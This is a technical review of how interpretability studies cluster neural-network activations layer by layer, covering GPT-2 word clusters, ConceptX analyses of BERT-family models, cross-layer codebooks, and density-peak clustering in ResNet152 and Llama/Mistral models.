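If 614 nouns and 614 other words took two routes of equal size, a V of 0.28 would put about 393 of the nouns on one route and 221 on the other. Guessing a word's class from its route would then be right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Chance would almost never produce such a difference in a table this small, so the association would be real but modest. V could be as high as 0.40 if the test included only the 596 words on the shared routes.

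Establishing a shift also requires measurements at several depths, not just one chi-square value, and they would have to show the relation to grammar growing stronger and the relation to meaning growing weaker.

It is also unclear whether GPT-2's layers create the grammatical groups or whether the groups are already present in the words' initial embeddings. As a control, *Part 1* of a LessWrong series on token clusters in transformers ran GPT-2 Large once with its trained weights and once with random ones. A similar control for the word study would keep the trained embeddings and randomise only the layers. If the words still moved towards grammatical groups, training of the layers could not be the reason.

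### Words in the first position

If GPT-2 received each word alone, every word was in the first position, where the model behaves unusually. GPT-2 processes a token using only that token and the ones before it, so the first token's activations depend on that token alone at every layer.

*The curious case of the bos token* examined the first position in GPT-2 Small, which held a special start token. One of the 768 coordinates in the residual stream, number 447, reached about 3,000. Activations at later positions were typically about a hundred times smaller. The increase came mainly from layer 2 (counting from 0). Much of the attention from later tokens goes to this first position, probably because attending there does little harm when no information is needed from the other tokens.

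These measurements do not show what happens to 1,228 different words in the first position, or how similar their activations would be. But other language models also produce very large values at the first position for many different inputs, so GPT-2 probably does the same when the input is a single word.

The effect on the clusters would depend on how much the large value varies. If it were 3,000 for every word, it would cancel out of the Euclidean distances. But if it were 3,000 for one word and 2,970 for another, this 1% difference would contribute 30 to the distance between them, about as much as a typical activation elsewhere would if it dropped to zero. K-means might then sort the words largely by this one number. Cosine similarity would hide the differences between words, as it does whenever they share a large component.

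A reorganisation at layer 2 in isolated words would be especially suspicious because the large value appears abruptly at that layer. An analyst could check by putting the start token before each word, which moves the word to the second position, or by leaving out coordinate 447. A transition that still appears with either change is more likely to reflect how GPT-2 handles ordinary text.

Many isolated words also have no definite grammatical class. "Run" is a noun in "a long run" and a verb in "they run", so the researcher has to choose a class for the word on its own. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* shows how much context can matter in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks. A colon took different routes depending on whether it marked a type in code, introduced something or separated hours from minutes. A study of colons without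 context would have found only one of these routes. *Representational Geometry Reveals How Context Structures Concept Spaces in Language Models* also studies how context changes a concept's representation, which most earlier work assumed was fixed.

### Why grammar might come late

A late shift towards grammar would make sense because GPT-2's task is to predict the next token. "Cat" and "table" mean different things, but "is" or "was" could follow either. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) averages activations over all the tokens in a medical note because, in a model of this type, the last token's activation encodes the prediction of the next token rather than a summary of the text. The same would apply to a single-word input, since its only token is also its last.

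*The curious case of the bos token* gives a small example of a prediction affecting late activations. In a test sentence, the activations at most positions were fairly similar, but at the last layer the position just after "You wo" stood out. GPT-2 was presumably almost certain there that "n't" came next.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) argue in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* that training a model to predict the next token leads it to encode both semantic and grammatical concepts. They trace these concepts to patterns in the training data, which they find using singular value decomposition, a method that breaks a large table into simpler patterns. The same activation can therefore contain both kinds of information.

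Whether meaning or grammar dominates the clusters may depend on how strongly each layer writes to the residual stream. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (2023) found that in GPT-2 XL, the largest version, the stream's length grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, excluding the start token, which behaves differently. Over those layers the length grew almost fivefold, so a component that stayed the same size would shrink to about a fifth of its original share of the stream.

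The researchers favour the explanation that old information in GPT-2 is hard to delete but easy to overshadow. Each layer rescales the stream before reading it, which makes it difficult to write the exact opposite of earlier information and cancel it out. If this is right, information about a word's meaning could remain in the stream while newer information about what comes next accounts for most of the distance between words. K-means would then stop grouping the words by meaning, even though the stream still contained that information.

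### Evidence that meaning remains

*A black box made less opaque part 1* began a series of LessWrong posts that used sparse autoencoders to examine layers 6, 8, 10 and 11 of GPT-2 Small. The second part compared texts with similar content in different forms, such as "8-3", "eight minus three" and "three less than eight". Other groups of texts contained computer code, social media posts, formal prose and phrases in three foreign languages.

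At layer 11, the result depended on which features the analysis counted. The five most selective features for each kind of text mostly responded to form. For different forms of the same topic, these sets of five had an average Jaccard index of 0.13, or about one shared feature out of five. Across all 24,576 features, however, the activations followed topic more than form. Texts on the same topic in different forms had an average cosine similarity of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for texts on different topics.

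Some of that similarity may come from shared vocabulary. "Eight minus three" and "three less than eight" share two words, and the informal social media posts share even more. The topics were also very broad, with all the computer code in one and all the foreign phrases in another, so they are only a rough measure of meaning.

Even so, the result need not conflict with Smigaj's. In the LessWrong series, "form" means notation or style, and all the variants of a sum can contain the same parts of speech. The series also used whole phrases and sentences, whose topic is much clearer than that of a single word. And it compared the full pattern of features, whereas k-means assigns each word to one of a limited number of clusters and may keep only the largest differences.

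Other studies that use whole prompts also find grouping by meaning. In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026), prompts converged towards semantic clusters in the late layers of GPT-2 Small and two newer models, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5. It included controls with shuffled layers, random embeddings and random labels. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2025) reports that language models often give semantically related prompts similar activations at particular layers. A shift to grammar in single words would therefore be a poor guide to what late layers do with longer texts. The best comparison would put the same 1,228 words into sentences and cluster them again.

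### Names that depend on the prompt

In Concept Trajectory Analysis, a language model names the clusters, and its prompt can influence whether the names are semantic or grammatical. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026), for example, prompts the model to describe the grammatical function of prefixes, suffixes and other word fragments. The prompt also includes a note about next-token prediction that changes with the depth of the layer. The paper states that this note is not a measured property of the layer. The classifiers in its tests do not receive the names.

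A prompt that gives different instructions for early and late layers would be a problem in a study that used the cluster names as evidence of a shift from meaning to grammar, because the instructions alone could make the names differ. The safest approach is to leave out the layer number, present clusters from all layers in random order, and use the same instructions for each.

Asking for distinctive names can cause a different problem. In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026), a language model names 64 k-means clusters of tokens from 3,000 documents. The prompt requires names that contrast with one another and gives most weight to the clearest examples of each cluster. The names are easier to tell apart as a result, but two clusters of nouns with slightly different topics may get names that mention only the topics and not that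 both contain nouns. A count of the nouns, verbs and adjectives in each cluster is better evidence for assessing Smigaj's claim than any name.

### A path that is 83% male

Smigaj also applied the method to a model that predicts heart disease and found a path on which 83% of the patients were men. This might mean that the model treats men and women differently, but the 83% first needs to be compared with the share of men in the data. Which dataset Smigaj used has not been verified.

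In the Cleveland heart disease data, a common choice for models of this kind, 206 of the 303 patients (68%) are men, so men would be overrepresented in a path where they make up 83%. But men account for 114 of the 139 patients who had heart disease, or 82%. If the model learned from these data and the path leads to a diagnosis of heart disease, even a model that made no mistakes would produce almost the same figure.

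Error rates would be more informative. If the model wrongly diagnosed 30% of healthy men but only 10% of healthy women, it would be treating the two groups differently in a way disease rates do not explain. The path could then help an analyst find the patients who account for the difference. The analyst could change only each patient's recorded sex and see whether the diagnosis changes.

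## Concepts found at each layer of BERT and its relatives

Smigaj's claim about GPT-2 has a larger and better documented precedent. Starting in 2022, a research group based mainly at the Qatar Computing Research Institute clustered hundreds of thousands of words at every layer of BERT and similar models. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, reads a sentence in both directions at once and learned by filling in missing words. The researchers took their words from real sentences, so every word had a context, and compared each layer's clusters with categories from linguistics.

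### From words in context to annotated clusters

Dalvi and colleagues began with 250,000 sentences of news text, about five million tokens. Ward's method needs memory that grows with the square of the number of points and reaches about 400 gigabytes for 200,000 activations, so they kept only about 210,000 tokens. They dropped function words such as "the", words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times. The study therefore mainly covers uncommon words, many of them names.

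When BERT split a word into pieces, the researchers averaged the activations of the pieces. They then formed 1,000 clusters at each layer, with an average of 210 tokens per cluster.

People annotated only the final layer, because the work is slow. Three annotators looked at 279 random clusters, along with the sentences the words came from. They judged whether each cluster was meaningful and whether it would still be meaningful if merged with its sibling, the neighbouring cluster in the tree that Ward's method builds. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.61 on the first question and 0.64 on the second, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of the 187 clusters considered for a merger, 142 formed a meaningful group with their sibling.

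Two of the sibling clusters contained decimal numbers, one for percentages, such as the 9.6 in "9.6%", and the other for sums of money, such as the 9.6 in "9.6 billion euros". A standard part-of-speech tagger gives both the same label, "cardinal number". Another cluster combined female family roles with "maid", "nanny" and "housekeeper". It also included "housekeeping" from a sentence about welfare staff that did not mention anyone's sex, which Dalvi and colleagues take as a sign of bias learned from the training text.

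The annotators ended up with 174 labels, of which 152 were about meaning, 11 about spelling or capitalisation, 10 about word forms and one about syntax. This doesn't rule out a late shift to grammar, because the figures count distinct labels, not clusters, and there are far more topics than parts of speech.

In an automatic comparison of the same final layer, however, the 1,000 clusters matched parts of speech most often (30%), followed by capitalisation (23%). Only 3.9% matched a category in WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. The two results are compatible because labels for meaning and grammar overlap, as they do for the GPT-2 words. An annotator labels German place names as places, while a tagger labels the same words as proper nouns. Whether a late layer seems to be organised by meaning or by grammar therefore depends partly on which categories the researcher uses.

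### Matching clusters to known categories

In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) automated the comparison to cover every layer of several models, and called the method ConceptX. In *ConceptX*, Alam, Dalvi and colleagues (2022) present an annotation platform of the same name, where people label clusters using the automatic matches as a starting point.

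A cluster c matches a category z if at least 90% of the cluster's words belong to the category:

|c ∩ z| / |c| ≥ 0.9

This is the directed overlap from cluster to category. A cluster of 20 adjectives matches "adjective" even though the language has thousands of others. The formula printed in the paper divides by the size of the category, but the paper's examples only make sense if the formula divides by the size of the cluster.

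The categories include shared letter sequences (n-grams), suffixes, capitalisation, parts of speech and semantic tags such as "person" or "day of the week". They also include two sets of syntactic tags, chunking tags for a word's place in a phrase and CCG tags for what it can combine with. WordNet and LIWC (a word list from psychology) supply groups based on meaning. BERT-based taggers with accuracies of 95% to 97% assigned the grammatical and semantic tags.

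Sajjad and colleagues clustered 25,000 different words in ten contexts each, again with 1,000 clusters per layer, in seven twelve-layer models. The table gives the share of clusters that matched, averaged over layers. "Coarse" means that the researchers merged related tags, for example all verb forms into "verb".

| Model | Any category | Any category, coarse tags | Part of speech | Part of speech, coarse tags |
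|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, cased | 47.2% | 61.5% | 13% | 42% |
| BERT, uncased | 50.4% | 63.6% | 16% | 43% |
| Multilingual BERT | 66.0% | 77.7% | 26% | 53% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 72.4% | 81.0% | 24% | 47% |
| RoBERTa | 50.1% | 62.9% | 18% | 43% |
| ALBERT | 51.6% | 64.0% | 17% | 42% |
| XLNet | 43.6% | 55.3% | 17% | 39% |

The two multilingual models, multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, have the highest totals. Sajjad and colleagues suggest that a harder training task makes a model learn more about language. They also describe a simpler cause for much of the lead, which is that multilingual models cut words into more and smaller pieces, producing many clusters of words that merely share some letters. In one model, n-grams accounted for up to 48% of the clusters. A model with a higher total is not necessarily better, since XLNet has the lowest total but outperforms BERT on a standard set of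 language tasks.

Many of the unmatched clusters are easy to understand. One combined countries with the related adjectives, and another held several forms of verbs about thinking. If a match can include up to three part-of-speech tags, the share of cased BERT's clusters that match rises from 13% to 38%. Some of this gain is automatic, because a rule that allowed every tag would match every cluster.

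Small clusters also match concepts too easily. Sajjad and colleagues give the example of a cluster of only "good" and "great", which counts as a group of adjectives, although any two adjectives would. The layer trends were much the same with 600 clusters instead of 1,000, and with a second sample of rarer words.

### What changes from layer to layer

In six of the seven models, n-grams, suffixes, WordNet and LIWC matched the most clusters in the low layers. Parts of speech, semantic tags and syntactic tags matched more clusters in higher layers, mostly around layers 8 to 10. No type of concept consistently matched the most clusters in the last layers, which Sajjad and colleagues attribute to the influence of the training task.

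Capitalisation is a lexical property, but its matches increased with depth because over 98% of the clusters that matched on capitals were groups of names. In the earlier BERT study, suffixes also differed from other letter sequences, peaking in the lower-middle layers. Dalvi and colleagues point out that "-ful" turns a noun into an adjective, whereas a sequence such as "ome" has no grammatical role.

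ALBERT's profile changed much less with depth than those of the other models. ALBERT uses the same weights at every layer, so its layers can specialise less.

These trends are easy to overstate because the plots divide each category's count by its own maximum. A category that peaks at 35 clusters reaches the same height as one that peaks at 300. For example, clusters of words that open a sentence appear in BERT almost only in the last layers, but even layer 12 has only 35 of them. Syntax is more prominent in the higher layers than in the lower ones, but on average no more than 7% of any model's clusters matched a chunking tag and no more than 14% matched a CCG tag.

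The declining fit with WordNet and LIWC labels does not show that the models lose information about meaning. Both resources give a word the same label in every sentence, whereas grammatical tags depend on context. As Sajjad and colleagues explain, the embedding layer fits such fixed labels best because it comes before any context is added. A higher layer that separates the "bank" of a river from a bank that lends money has captured more about meaning, but labels that ignore context cannot reflect this.

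### Clusters after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a particular task. In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) asked how much of the original, or base, model's grouping remains after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned BERT, XLM-RoBERTa and ALBERT on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, detecting hate speech, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They then ran the same text through the base and fine-tuned models and formed 600 clusters at each layer. They counted two clusters as a match if at least 95% of the words in one were also in the other, and included only clusters with more than five different words.

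After the models were fine-tuned on film reviews, their lower layers still shared many clusters with the base models. This overlap shrank with depth and was gone by the last layers. In ALBERT, only the first two or three layers overlapped at all, probably because a change to its shared weights affects every layer.

Even at the embedding layer, only 52% of clusters matched in BERT, 46% in XLM-RoBERTa and 38% in ALBERT. Durrani and colleagues conclude that every layer changes substantially. However, fine-tuning usually alters the embeddings only slightly, so a figure near 50% may reflect the test more than any change in the model. A cluster of 20 words fails to match if it loses two of them, and small shifts in the activations can lead Ward's method to merge different groups. One way to check how much overlap to expect when nothing important has changed is to add a little random noise to the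 base model's activations and cluster them again.

This problem affects the comparison with linguistic categories less, because one group of past-tense verbs can replace another without changing the count. In the model tuned on film reviews, BERT's part-of-speech clusters fell below 5% in the upper layers. Tuning BERT to label parts of speech instead raised the maximum at any layer from 23% to about 84%. So the upper layers lose grammar when the new task makes little use of it, not because of fine-tuning in itself.

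Durrani and colleagues looked for clusters that matched the task labels by checking which sentences the words came from. They counted a cluster as positive if at least 95% of its words came from positive reviews. The base models had only neutral clusters. In the tuned models, positive and negative clusters appeared in the final layers, or from layer 3 onwards in ALBERT. Results were similar for hate speech, and adding words from such clusters to the start of a sentence often changed the model's prediction.

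The researchers found no such clusters for the third task. Its label describes the relation between two sentences, which groups of individual words may not reveal. The method therefore seems better suited to tasks where single words are strong clues.

### K-means on much larger datasets

Because of the memory limit, these findings came from small, heavily filtered samples. *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models* (Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani, 2024) compared Ward's method with two less computationally demanding methods, k-means and the Leaders algorithm, which first replaces groups of nearby points with their averages and then applies Ward's method to the averages.

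There is no correct set of clusters to compare the results with, so the researchers created a situation in which they knew roughly what to expect. They tuned BERT to label parts of speech, which makes its upper layers organise words by those labels. They then measured alignment, the share of the 600 clusters that matched a tag at the 95% threshold, and coverage, the share of tags that at least one cluster matched. These are the results for the last layer:

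| Algorithm | Words in context | Alignment | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | 245,000 | 47.8% | 60.0% |
| K-means | 245,000 | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| Leaders, then Ward | 906,000 | 62.0% | 71.1% |
| K-means | 906,000 | 68.3% | 75.5% |

On the larger dataset, k-means needed about 14 gigabytes of memory and nine hours of computation. Ward's method needed 450 gigabytes and almost 14 hours for a dataset about a quarter of the size.

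The memory saved by k-means is decisive, but its better alignment may not carry over to models that haven't been tuned to sort words into classes. That tuning tends to produce compact groups, which suit k-means. In the original BERT model, Dalvi and colleagues tried assigning new words to the nearest centroid and found it inaccurate because the clusters had irregular shapes. K-means uses the same rule, so it would have drawn different borders there.

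Hawasly and colleagues also applied k-means to Meta's 32-layer Llama-2-7B. At layer 20, 27.5% of the clusters matched a part of speech, and the clusters covered 56% of the tags. When the researchers removed words that occurred fewer than five or more than 1,000 times, coverage fell to 29%. This drop is better evidence that filtering can hide whole categories than that large datasets reveal more structure, which is how the researchers interpret it. The most frequent words in English are mostly determiners, prepositions and pronouns, and a dataset without them can hardly produce clusters that match those tags. The effect of filtering matters for the earlier BERT studies because they filtered their words too.

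### Net change and individual movement

ConceptX describes the mix of clusters at each layer, for example how many consist of nouns. The mix can stay the same while the members change places. Suppose a model groups 16 words as follows:

| Layer 8 | Layer 9 |
|---|---|
| cat, dog, horse, cow | cat, dog, table, chair |
| table, chair, lamp, desk | horse, cow, lamp, desk |
| run, jump, swim, climb | run, jump, cook, bake |
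| cook, bake, fry, boil | swim, climb, fry, boil |

Both layers have two clusters of nouns and two of verbs, so a count by part of speech shows no change. But every cluster has split in half. Even the best pairing of clusters across the two layers keeps only eight of the 16 words with their group, and the adjusted Rand index is 0.17. The count by part of speech measures only net change, so it can stay the same while many words move between clusters.

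Finer categories reveal some of this movement. WordNet separates animals from furniture, so fewer clusters would match its categories at the later layer. It would not reveal a change in which two clusters of footballers' names exchanged half their members.

The mix can also change when very few words change clusters. A cluster of 20 words with 18 nouns just reaches the 90% threshold. If a verb replaces one of the nouns, the share falls to 85% and the layer has one fewer noun cluster.

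The rise of grammatical clusters in BERT therefore makes it plausible that the model as a whole shifts from grouping words by meaning to grouping them by grammar, but it doesn't show that any particular word moved between such groups. Smigaj's study of GPT-2 makes that kind of claim about individual words because it follows each word's path.

An appendix by Durrani and colleagues comes closer to measuring movement by comparing the words in each cluster across the layers of a base model. Up to layer 5, as many as 40% of the clusters had a match at another layer. In higher layers, fewer than 10% did, although the base models had part-of-speech clusters throughout. This suggests that words regroup a lot between layers even while the mix of concept types stays fairly stable.

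The exact amount of movement is uncertain. The strict threshold exaggerates it, for the same reason as in the fine-tuning comparison, but comparing word lists can miss it, because a word stays on a cluster's list even if nine of its ten occurrences have moved to other clusters. A transition table of the individual occurrences would determine the amount without new data.

### Concepts that link two layers

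*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* presents Latent Concept Attribution (LACOAT), which uses the clusters to explain individual predictions. LACOAT first finds the words that contributed most to a prediction, using integrated gradients, which adds up each word's effect on the output as the input changes in small steps from a blank to the real text. A simple classifier then assigns each important word's activation to a cluster, and the other words in that cluster serve as the explanation. For instance, if the important word in a film review is "flat", a cluster with "dull" and "lifeless" would show which sense of the word the model used.

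LACOAT works with one layer at a time. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, used it as the clustering baseline for a method that connects two layers. Their concern is that the residual stream carries much of the same information from layer to layer, so that separate analyses keep finding the same things. The method, called CLVQ-VAE, works as follows:

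1. Take a word's activation at a lower layer, such as layer 8 of BERT, and adjust it slightly.
2. Replace it with one of 400 learned vectors, which together form the codebook. K-means provides their starting positions. During training, the method picks at random among the five nearest vectors, favouring closer ones, so that more of the codebook comes into use.
3. Use the chosen vectors for all the words in the text to predict their activations at a higher layer, such as layer 12.
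4. Adjust the whole system to make the predictions more accurate.

This method still groups the lower layer's activations, since only these determine which vector a word is assigned. Unlike ordinary clusters, though, the groups depend partly on what helps predict the higher layer. The network that makes the prediction also receives the adjusted activations from step 1, so some information can bypass the codebook.

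In a version of RoBERTa fine-tuned on film reviews, the word "entertainment" received different vectors depending on the review. Its vector from a negative review fell in a cluster where 91% of the words came from negative reviews, and its vector from a positive review fell in a cluster where 97% came from positive reviews. These clusters resemble the positive and negative ones that Durrani and colleagues found.

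Garg and colleagues tested the concepts by removing them. They trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict the label of a text from a single vector x that represents the whole text at the lower layer. They then found the text's most important word, took the vector e of its concept, and removed that direction:

x′ = x − ((x · e) / (e · e)) × e

If removing a direction lowers the probe's accuracy, that direction carried information about the label. The table gives the probe's accuracy on film reviews after the removal, so lower is better. The sparse autoencoder and the last method both link two layers.

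| Model | Clustering (LACOAT) | Sparse autoencoder | Codebook, one layer | Codebook, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 62.7% | 43.6% | 6.3% | 5.9% |
| BERT | 77.6% | 46.6% | 76.2% | 53.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 77.8% | 90.9% | 80.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.4% | 87.3% | 61.4% | 61.1% |

The most striking result is for RoBERTa, where the probe's accuracy fell from about 88% to 5.9%, a relative drop of 93%. A version of the codebook that reconstructs its own layer caused almost as large a drop, so the link between layers explains little of the effect. Guessing between two labels would achieve roughly 50%, so the probe was giving the wrong answer nearly every time rather than simply lacking information. This is probably because the removed direction differs from text to text. Removing a positive direction from positive reviews and a negative one from negative reviews can make each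 kind look like the other.

Garg and colleagues ran the test on four models and three datasets, including toxic comments and news topics. The two-layer codebook was the best method in five of the twelve combinations, clustering in three, the one-layer codebook in two, and sparse autoencoders in two. Clustering beat the two-layer codebook on all three datasets with Llama-2. The two-layer codebook lowered accuracy by over five percentage points more than the one-layer codebook in only three combinations. The largest gap was for toxic comments in RoBERTa, where accuracy after removal was 61% with the two-layer codebook and 90% with the one-layer codebook.

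As a control, the researchers removed a codebook vector other than the one assigned to the important word. This did less damage in eight of the nine combinations they checked, so the effect is usually specific to the chosen concept. But the probe is separate from the language model, so its errors show only that the direction carries information about the label. Showing that the model uses this direction to make its own prediction would require an intervention inside the model, like Wang and Lu's replacement test.

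Fourteen people also guessed the model's prediction from a picture of the words in a concept, without seeing the review. They were right 78% of the time with concepts from the two-layer codebook and 54% with concepts from clustering, barely better than chance. The test used only 19 reviews, so the difference is about four or five reviews.

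## Density peaks in image networks and language models

Hawasly and colleagues chose in advance to divide the activations at a layer of BERT into 600 clusters. Researchers in Trieste, including Diego Doimo and Alessandro Laio, look for reorganisation without setting the number of clusters beforehand. They use neighbourhood overlap, which measures how many of its nearest neighbours an input keeps from layer to layer, and density-peak clustering, which finds the regions where activations are densest.

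In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020) applied both to an image classifier with over 150 layers. Neighbours changed slowly through most of the network, and groups that matched the classes appeared only in the last dozen layers. Nucleation, in physics, is the start of a change of state, as when the first droplets form in a vapour.

### Neighbourhood overlap

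For each input, the analyst lists the k nearest neighbours at two layers, l and m, and calculates the share of neighbours that are on both lists. Neighbourhood overlap is the average over all N inputs:

χ(l, m) = (1/N) × Σᵢ |Bₗ(i) ∩ Bₘ(i)| / k

where Bₗ(i) is the set of input i's k nearest neighbours at layer l. It runs from 0 (all neighbours replaced) to 1 (all kept). Suppose three images lie on a line at each of two layers, and k = 1:

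| Image | Position at layer 1 | Nearest neighbour | Position at layer 2 | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (cat) | 0 | B | 0 | B |
| B (dog) | 1 | A | 2 | C |
| C (dog) | 3 | B | 3 | B |

A and C keep their neighbour and B does not, so the overlap is 2/3.

A second version compares a layer with the class labels. It is the average share of an input's neighbours that belong to its own class. At layer 1 only C has a neighbour of its own class, for a score of 1/3. At layer 2 both dogs do, so the score rises to 2/3. (The only cat can never score.)

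With many inputs, very little overlap is expected by chance. For 90,000 images and k = 30, two random neighbour lists share 0.03% of their members on average, so even an overlap of a few per cent indicates some relation. But the measure only detects local changes. If two tight groups move next to each other without mixing, every input keeps its neighbours and the overlap stays at 1, although k-means might now put both groups in one cluster.

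### How density-peak clustering works

The density around an activation is the number of neighbours divided by the volume they occupy. That volume depends on the number of dimensions. Using the layer's width as this number would give badly wrong densities, because activations usually vary in far fewer directions. The method therefore starts from the intrinsic dimension d, the number of independent variables needed to describe the data locally. For example, a crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2 although it sits in three-dimensional space.

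The estimator compares the distance to an input's kth neighbour with the distance to its 2kth. To take in twice as many points, the radius has to double on a line, but it grows by only 41% on a surface and 7% in ten dimensions. The growth in radius therefore reveals d. The clustering then takes four steps:

1. Estimate the density at each input i as ρᵢ = k / (N × ω × rᵢᵈ), where rᵢ is the distance to the kth neighbour and ω is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions.
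2. Mark an input as a peak if it is denser than all its k neighbours and is not itself among the k neighbours of any denser input.
3. Give every other input the label of its nearest denser neighbour. Following these links uphill always ends at a peak.
4. Find the saddle between each pair of adjacent clusters, which is the densest point on their border. Merge the two if the peak is not clearly denser than the saddle.

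The last step is the noise test. Random gaps in the data produce small bumps in density, so the method merges two clusters when

log ρ(peak) − log ρ(saddle) < 2Z × √( (4k + 2) / (k(k + 1)) )

where Z sets how strict the test is. With k = 30 and Z = 1.6, the software's default, a peak has to be about 3.2 times as dense as the saddle to survive.

The saddles also show how clusters are related. The higher the saddle between two peaks, the more alike their clusters are, so merging clusters in order of saddle height, highest first, produces a hierarchy.

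### The last dozen layers of ResNet152

The main network in the 2020 study was ResNet152, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Doimo and colleagues used 90,000 images, 300 from each of 300 classes, and set k to 30. The images came from the network's training data, so the class structure may be cleaner than for new photographs.

The first layer replaced about 80% of the neighbours each image had in the raw pixels. From there to layer 142, each analysed layer kept about 95% of the neighbours from the previous one, and it took 20 to 30 layers to replace half of them. The next analysed layer after 142 kept only 55%.

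*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025), a doctoral thesis completed in 2022, describes this stretch in more detail. The right-hand column below uses the adjusted Rand index to compare the density-peak clusters with the 300 classes.

| Layer | Neighbours in the same class | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| 142 | 10% | About 0 |
| 145 | 20% | 0.02 |
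| 148 | 50% | 0.12 |
| 151 | 70% | 0.4 |
| 153 (output) | 83% | About 0.6 |

The change is abrupt for a network of this depth, but it takes several steps, and images gain neighbours of their own class before the classes separate into clusters. At layer 151, an average of 70% of an image's neighbours shared its class, but many images had almost only neighbours of their own class while others still had almost none. The comparison with nucleation is based partly on this mixture of ordered and disordered images.

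Layer 142 is also the last layer before the network shrinks its grids of values. Neighbours changed noticeably at earlier shrinking steps too, so the shrinking probably explains some of the fall to 55%, but it cannot explain the class structure, which did not appear at those earlier steps.

### From animals to breeds of dog

The density peaks show what the groups contained before they matched the classes. In the raw pixels there were two large peaks, one mostly of light images and one mostly of dark ones. By layer 34 they had merged into a single peak. At layer 97 there were again two large peaks, one mostly of animals and one mostly of artefacts. These two still contained 97% of the images at layer 142.

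These two peaks matched the animal and artefact labels only loosely, with an adjusted Rand index that reached 0.22. At that score, about 73% of each peak would belong to its main category if the two peaks were equal in size and the two categories were too.

After layer 142 the two peaks broke up. Layer 145 had small peaks for certain spiders, for cars (convertibles, minivans and beach wagons) and for a few similar dog breeds, such as Samoyeds and chows. Layer 148 had peaks for birds, insects, ships and buildings, and some for single classes such as piggy banks. From layer 152 on, there was roughly one peak per class.

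The index for animals and artefacts then fell to 0, but the family tree of the final peaks shows that the distinction survived. Animals were mostly on one side, with mammals separate from other animals, and the highest saddles joined similar breeds of dog. The adjusted Rand index can be near 0 even when clusters are pure, because it also falls when a group is split among many clusters. If 300 equal clusters each held a single class, and half the classes were animals, the index for animals and artefacts would be only 0.007.

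Doimo and colleagues infer the order of these splits from what each peak contains. A transition table would show directly whether the birds at layer 148 all came from the animal peak at layer 142 or whether some were among the artefacts there. The researchers released each image's peak number for the layers they analysed, so anyone could build the table and the cluster paths.

### When a transition is sudden

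The late transition is common to convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Doimo measured the overlap with the class labels in ten of them and found that it rose mainly near the output, and more steeply in deeper networks. The transition was more gradual in a vision transformer, where clusters dominated by a single class first appeared in the middle of the network. By block 15 of 24, about 58% of an image's neighbours shared its class.

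In iGPT, an image generator trained without class labels, the share of an image's neighbours that belonged to the same class peaked at 35% around layer 20 and fell to zero by the last layer. The late layers of GPT-2 may stop grouping words by meaning for a similar reason.

The sharpness of the transition also depends on the dataset. When the researchers trained the same ResNet152 architecture on handwritten digits, 78% of an image's neighbours already shared its class in the raw pixels, so the network had little left to separate. On CIFAR-10 and on a harder version of the digits, the class overlap rose smoothly from layer 34. The digit and CIFAR-10 networks that *PathFinder* and *Cluster Paths* examined therefore probably lack a sharp transition.

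Whether the transition looks sharp also depends on the measure. Doimo trained linear probes to predict the label at different layers. The probes' accuracy on the 300 classes rose almost in a straight line through ResNet152, including the many layers where the density peaks were unrelated to the classes. Linear centred kernel alignment also rose steadily from the early layers.

So information about the classes was present long before they formed clusters. A probe needs only a direction that separates two classes, even if the space between them is full of images, whereas density-peak clustering needs a sparse region between them. The classes move apart suddenly after layer 142. A probe is therefore better for finding where a network first distinguishes cats from dogs, and density peaks for finding where it stops mixing them.

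### Exam questions in Llama and Mistral

Four years later, *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) used the same clustering to compare two ways of preparing a language model for a task. Few-shot prompting puts solved examples before the question without changing the model's weights. Fine-tuning trains the weights on the task beforehand, so the question needs no examples.

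They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: three from Meta's Llama 2 family, two from Llama 3, and Mistral 7B. The models answered questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects with answers A to D. They used up to 200 questions per subject, 9,181 in all, and recorded each layer's activation for the last token of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer, so each question gave one point per layer.

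In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the landscape changed at about layers 16 and 17:

- The intrinsic dimension rose to its maximum near layer 16 and fell steeply over the next three layers. The maximum was 14 without examples, 16.5 with five examples and 21 after fine-tuning.
- With examples in the prompt, the number of density peaks was mostly between 60 and 70 in the first half, close to the number of subjects. After layer 16 it was between 10 and 20.
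- The share of questions well inside a cluster, and so reliably assigned, was higher in the first half. It was about 60% with five examples but only about 20% without examples or after fine-tuning.

The other models showed a similar division, though the peak in dimension was weaker in Llama 2 and absent in its smallest version. On about 6,700 questions from other collections, the dimension for Llama 3 8B again peaked at layer 15 or 16.

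The next table gives the highest agreement (adjusted Rand index) between clusters and subjects in the first half, and the typical agreement between clusters and answer letters in the second half.

| Model | Subjects, no examples | Subjects, five examples | Answers, five examples | Answers, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
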